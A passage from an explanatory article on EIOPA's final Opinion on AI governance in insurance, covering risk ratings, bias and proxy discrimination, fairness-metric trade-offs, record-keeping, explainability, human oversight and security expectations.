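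Two gaps remain. EIOPA mentions intellectual property as the obstacle, but a chatbot vendor that builds on another company's model may not know what data that company used. EIOPA also made no exception for bought-in systems in its expectation about training-data records, so insurers have to infer from paragraph 3.11 that other evidence is acceptable.

### An illustration with three systems

The ratings in this hypothetical example are not EIOPA's. Suppose a motor insurer uses three AI systems. It built a machine-learning model that automatically sets premiums for 200,000 customers. It bought a chatbot that explains how to make a claim and collects accident details, while staff decide the claims. It also uses a language model to summarise internal memos that contain no customer data.

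| | Motor-pricing model | Claims chatbot | Memo summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 200,000 | Those who make a claim | None directly |
| Data | Personal data on a large scale | Accident details, possibly injuries | Internal text |
| Autonomy | Sets prices itself | Answers customers, but decides no claims | Drafts for staff |
| Effect of failure on the insurer | Wrong premiums across the business | Delays and complaints | Slight |
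| Severity and likelihood | High, medium | Medium, medium | Low, medium |
| Overall rating | High | Medium | Low |
| Assessment | Comprehensive | Moderately detailed | Brief |
| Records | Training data, testing data and modelling methods | Provider's information, contract and the insurer's own tests | A short note of the purpose and expected impact |
| Main controls | Bias checks, fairness metrics, explanations on request, testing before and after release | Notice that it is AI, testing with sample claims, checks of conversations, transfer to staff | Basic security and instructions to check important summaries |

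The pricing model would be a higher-risk use even if the insurer had decades of experience with similar models, because the number of customers, the compulsory cover and the effect on premium income make the possible harm severe. When the possible harm is severe, the overall rating falls to medium only if failure is unlikely.

The chatbot's rating depends on what the insurer lets it do. If it could reject small claims without human review, it would be acting on its own and its errors could cost customers money. Its rating would then probably rise to high, even with the same software. The 2021 report also lists outsourcing among the indicators of likelihood, because a firm may find it harder to judge the quality of a tool it did not build, so buying the chatbot does not lighten the expectations.

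The summariser needs very little control as long as staff use it only for internal memos. If claims handlers started using it to condense medical reports and relied on the summaries when deciding claims, it would process sensitive data and influence decisions about customers, so the insurer would need to assess it again.

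## What should insurers do about bias, records, explanations and human oversight?

After an insurer rates a system such as the motor-pricing model as higher-risk, it has to decide what each control should involve. Insurance Europe thought EIOPA's draft contained some expectations that no insurer could meet, such as data without bias, and others that do not suit generative AI.

### Bias in the data

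In draft paragraph 3.13, EIOPA called for training and testing data to be "accurate, complete, representative and free of bias". In draft paragraph 3.18, it also described accurate data as "free of bias", but then told undertakings to assess and correct potential biases, which would be unnecessary if the data had none.

Insurance Europe called this unrealistic, because a firm may discover bias only after a model has processed the data or when someone examines its results. Suppose an insurer trains a claims model on its own past decisions, and its staff used to doubt claims from one district more than others. No single record looks wrong, and the insurer may notice the pattern only when the model starts to reject claims from that district. The federation wanted firms to check for bias as early as makes sense and to keep checking frequently after deployment. It asked EIOPA to delete "free of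 bias" or at least to write "unwanted bias".

The AAE shared the objection. It proposed that insurers show they have taken "reasonable steps" to identify and mitigate bias, since some biases are unknown or unavoidable, particularly in models trained on large amounts of internet data. Commain, for BETTER FINANCE, also accepted that perfect data is often hard to obtain. He said insurers could use imperfect data for minor internal processes if they could prove that they understood its effect on the results and had effective monitoring, human oversight and redress. He added that they should abandon the system if the data was bad enough.

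EIOPA dropped the phrase "free of bias" from the final Opinion. Under paragraphs 3.14 and 3.19, undertakings should make "reasonable efforts" to remove biases in the data, and should document and address its limitations. EIOPA did not adopt the phrase "unwanted bias", which would have left unclear who decides which biases are unwanted. It also did not adopt Commain's limit, so an insurer cannot tell from the Opinion when data is too poor to use.

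EIOPA also removed "representative" from both paragraphs, although Insurance Europe had not objected to it. This is a loss, because unrepresentative data is a common cause of bias. A model trained on data from very few drivers over 80 will price them badly even if every record about them is accurate.

### Proxy discrimination

The biases that insurers should try to remove now include "potential unlawful proxy discriminatory variables". EIOPA explains in a footnote that proxy discrimination occurs when a firm infers a sensitive characteristic that it may not use, such as ethnicity, from one that seems legitimate, such as location.

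EIOPA's example comes from the Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats*, the 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice ended different premiums for men and women. A motor insurer may charge more for a car with a larger engine, even though men statistically drive more powerful cars, but it may not set premiums by the customer's size or weight, which also correlate with sex. Engine size plausibly affects the risk whoever is driving, whereas body size indicates little to a motor insurer beyond the driver's likely sex, though the footnote does not give this reason. Under the guidelines, insurers should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies its use and the use is appropriate and necessary.

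This test suits a model with a few variables that an actuary can examine one by one. A machine-learning model can combine dozens of harmless-looking variables into a good proxy for someone's ethnicity, leaving no single variable to remove. The insurer would have to compare the model's results across ethnic groups, but as the AAE pointed out, insurers often lack the data. The AAE suggested guidance on indirect tests for such cases, but the final Opinion contains none.

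### Fairness metrics

A fairness metric measures whether a system treats groups or individuals equally by some definition. EIOPA listed five in the annex to its draft. Insurance Europe wanted the reference to them deleted because it saw nothing in the list specific to insurance. That was an exaggeration, since under one of the metrics people with the same risk profile should pay the same premium. But EIOPA illustrated the other four with examples from recruitment, medical diagnosis and marketing, not underwriting or claims.

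The more serious difficulty is that the metrics can conflict with each other and with the way insurers set prices. Three definitions matter most here:

- Demographic parity means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equalised odds means that the system is right equally often in each group, both about people who should get the favourable decision and about people who should not.
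- Actuarial fairness means that customers with the same risk pay the same price.

Suppose an insurer has two groups of 100 drivers and charges each driver a premium exactly equal to the claims it expects from them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk drivers, with expected claims of €300 a year | 80 | 50 |
| High-risk drivers, with expected claims of €600 a year | 20 | 50 |
| Share of drivers who pay the low price | 80% | 50% |
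| Average price | €360 | €450 |

These prices are actuarially fair, and they satisfy equalised odds because the insurer makes no mistakes in either group. But they fail demographic parity, since 80% of group A and 50% of group B get the low price. To bring both groups to 65% without changing its total income, the insurer would have to charge 15 low-risk drivers in group A €600 and 15 high-risk drivers in group B €300.

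Real models make mistakes, and then equalised odds can conflict with charging by risk too. Suppose the model correctly identifies 80% of the low-risk drivers and 80% of the high-risk drivers in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who pay the low price | 68 | 50 |
| Their average expected claims | €318 | €360 |
| Drivers who pay the high price | 32 | 50 |
| Their average expected claims | €450 | €540 |

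Equalised odds hold, but drivers in group B now cost the insurer more than drivers in group A who pay the same price. A larger share of group B is high-risk, so a driver the model labels high-risk is more likely to be high-risk in group B than in group A.

Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, argues that insurers should judge prices by calibration, another metric in the annex. It considers a pricing model calibrated if its cost predictions are unbiased for each group. Calibration fits actuarial fairness much better than demographic parity does, but it can conflict with the rule on proxies. If men cost more to insure than women with the same car and driving record, a model that doesn't use sex will underestimate the men's claims. Adding the driver's height would improve calibration, but height would then be the kind of proxy for sex that the Commission's guidelines rule out.

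The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) had asked EIOPA which definition of fairness it expected firms to use, and warned that fairness metrics could mislead if firms applied them uncritically. In the final Opinion, EIOPA kept the table but added that some group metrics "could contradict" actuarial fairness in underwriting. It said firms should treat the metrics with caution and adopt those that best suit their business and their uses of AI. The AAE's working group later called this approach "proportionate and realistic".

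It is realistic, but it leaves supervisors with little to compare, since two motor insurers can choose different metrics and each report that its prices are fair. The metrics are easier to apply to fraud detection, where the insurer is not charging for risk. Equalised odds would then mean that honest claimants in every group are equally likely to be flagged. Flagging the same share of claims in every ethnic group, which is how Burning Cost describes equalised odds, is demographic parity.

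### Records

To illustrate the records that undertakings could keep for higher-risk uses, EIOPA lists eleven entries in Annex I. Together they cover:

- why the firm uses AI, how the system fits into its IT, and who designed and implemented it
- how the firm collected, labelled, prepared and later improved the data, and how it dealt with possible bias
- why it chose one type of algorithm over others, which software libraries it used, and what the model's limitations are
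- the code of every model that goes into use
- how it measures performance, what level is satisfactory, and when it reviews or retrains the model
- how it protects the model from attack and manipulation
- the impact assessment, and how the firm's governance measures address the risks.

For high-impact applications only, the annex adds the training data itself and the model's hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), including pseudo-random seeds. Many training methods shuffle the data or start from random values, and a seed is the number the computer uses to generate that apparent randomness. With the same seed, data, code and library versions, a developer can usually rebuild the same model and check how it reached a disputed price. A firm that finds this too burdensome may use other measures that keep the model auditable and the firm accountable. Paragraph 3.23 of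 the final Opinion mentions records of training data without limiting them to high-impact systems, so a description of the data is presumably enough for other systems.

Apart from the wording changes already described, the list is the same as in the draft. Insurance Europe objected to its status and its use for bought-in systems. The AAE noted that some AI systems do not allow strict reproducibility, and asked whether firms had to achieve it or only make a reasonable effort. It also pointed to the environmental impact of storing large datasets continuously. EIOPA changed the purpose of the records from "to ensure" reproducibility and traceability to "to enable" them. The new wording leans towards requiring only a reasonable effort, but does not fully answer the AAE's question.

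### Explaining a system's results

In draft paragraph 3.25, EIOPA expected insurers to ensure they could meaningfully explain an AI system's outcomes. They could use a simpler model, or supplementary tools such as LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. If a driver's premium is €520 and the average is €400, it might attribute €70 of the difference to age and €60 to location, and subtract €10 for the type of car. LIME approximates the complex model with a simple one that is valid only for cases similar to the one being explained.

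Insurance Europe supported transparency but argued that the right explanation depends on context. An insurer should be able to withhold details of a fraud-detection model from some audiences, because fraudsters could use them to manipulate the model. Auditors might still need an explanation of its safety and performance, and a claimant whom the insurer turned down might need one about fairness. The federation also asked for more flexibility for generative AI, because large language models often cannot be explained "in simple human-understandable terms" and a strict explainability requirement could hinder their use.

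Commain distinguished three levels of explainability:

- At the highest level, the firm can explain its AI governance: why it chose a model, how it tested it, what limitations it found, and how it monitors the risks.
- At the intermediate level, it can explain the process by which the model produces results.
- At the lowest level, it can explain how the model produced one particular decision.

He wanted insurers to aim for all three, but thought it unrealistic to expect every employee to explain a model. Staff should at least know the firm's policy on AI and whom a customer can ask about a decision. If the firm cannot explain how a model produces a result, it should still be able to have a person process the same data and compare the results. That is practical for a claim with photographs of a damaged car, but much less so for a price that depends on dozens of variables.

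EIOPA had already partly addressed the federation's point about language models in the draft, which allowed closer human oversight and other safeguards to compensate for a lack of explainability. In the final text, EIOPA acknowledges that there is often a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and keeps this option for systems that process images, video or text, but only where there are "no suitable alternatives". An insurer that wants to use a language model to decide claims should therefore first check whether a more explainable system would be suitable. This is stricter than the draft and closer to the position of the AAE, whose members favoured a clearer stance that might restrict unexplainable models in high-impact uses. EIOPA also followed the AAE in accepting statistical explanations when firms justify and document them, and in moving LIME and SHAP to a footnote to avoid seeming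 to endorse them.

Under paragraph 3.28 of the final Opinion, insurers should adapt their explanations to the audience. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, and customers should get a simple, non-technical explanation on request. EIOPA added that insurers that base a decision on an AI system should, where relevant, tell intermediaries, so that a broker can meet its own duties to the customer.

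EIOPA made no explicit exception for fraud detection, though its wording leaves insurers some room to withhold details. An insurer could tell a claimant that an automated check found an inconsistency between the repair invoice and the accident report, and that an employee then reviewed the claim. It would not have to tell the claimant about the model's other signals or thresholds, but the supervisor could still expect a full explanation.

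The larger weakness is that customers have to ask for an explanation. Commain wanted firms to tell people, before they buy a policy, about any AI system used to provide it and to say where they can find out what data the system uses. EIOPA did not add this. A customer who never deals with a chatbot may not know that AI set the premium, and so would have no reason to ask.

### Human oversight

An insurer whose system settles 1,000 small claims a day can put an employee "in the loop" to approve every decision before it takes effect. Or it can keep staff "on the loop", where the system decides by itself while they monitor its refusal rates, check samples and intervene if something looks wrong.

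Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to acknowledge that oversight of the whole system is enough, because approving every decision would defeat the purpose of automation. It wanted automated oversight for low-risk applications, with people intervening for material decisions or anomalies. The AAE "strongly" supported a human in the loop, which it considered essential to people's right to challenge or understand automated decisions.

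EIOPA did not require a person in every decision in the draft, and it uses neither term in the final Opinion. It expects effective internal controls throughout a system's life and, where necessary, more human oversight of systems that firms cannot fully explain. An insurer could reasonably defend monitoring alone for small payments, but would have more trouble defending it for automatic refusals of large claims. Article 22 of the GDPR separately gives people safeguards, including human intervention, against certain fully automated decisions. Approving each decision can also be a formality, since an employee who approved 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each.

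EIOPA's draft made the members of an insurer's board, which Solvency II calls the administrative, management or supervisory body, responsible for the use of AI and for defining and communicating the firm's policy on it. Insurance Europe also objected to this, saying it was a job for executive managers because the board generally has an oversight function. Commain, by contrast, wrote that board members need not know every system in detail but should be liable, because liability gives them a reason to spend time supervising AI.

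EIOPA kept the board responsible for both. The federation's objection is weaker than it looks. In countries with separate management and supervisory boards, the regulation that supplements Solvency II assigns the board's role to the management board, which consists of executives, unless national law specifies otherwise. The objection is stronger for a company with a single board made up largely of non-executive directors, but even there managers can draft the policy for the board to adopt. Article 40 of Solvency II, which EIOPA does not cite, already makes the board ultimately responsible for the insurer's compliance with insurance law.

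EIOPA did soften the duties of other staff. In the draft, the compliance and audit functions were to "ensure" that the use of AI complied with the law, whereas in the final text they "verify" it. The new wording describes their work better, since an auditor can find a breach but cannot guarantee that none will occur. Training is now for "relevant staff" and adapted to their roles, as the AAE had suggested.

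### Accuracy and security

In draft paragraph 3.34, EIOPA expected insurers to measure performance with metrics, including those for accuracy, recall and fairness. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant cases that the system finds. Insurers need both because, if 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that flags no claims is 98% accurate but has a recall of zero.

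Insurance Europe wanted "where appropriate" added to the Opinion's text on using metrics. It argued that traditional accuracy metrics do not work for generative AI because the same question can produce different answers, so a firm cannot directly measure accuracy as a percentage on test data. This overstates the problem. An insurer can ask a chatbot 200 questions about its policies five times each and have staff grade the 1,000 answers. If 940 are correct, the accuracy is 94%, and the repetitions also show how consistent the chatbot is. Grading free text takes more work and judgement than checking a yes-or-no prediction, but some generative AI tasks, such as extracting the total from an invoice, normally have one right answer.

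EIOPA added "where appropriate", but applied it only to fairness metrics, not to accuracy or recall. Under paragraph 3.36 of the final Opinion, undertakings should use metrics "including, where appropriate, fairness metrics". This is closer to what the AAE had asked for. EIOPA also added that the metrics should help firms notice when a model's performance drifts or its data deteriorates, which was another of the AAE's concerns.

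EIOPA left its main security expectation unchanged: AI systems should withstand attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data to change a model's behaviour, and firms should have fall-back plans. In a joint statement on 31 July 2026, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities warned that frontier AI models can rapidly find and exploit vulnerabilities, including in infrastructure that many firms share. According to EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), they encouraged financial firms to adjust how they prevent, detect and manage such risks.
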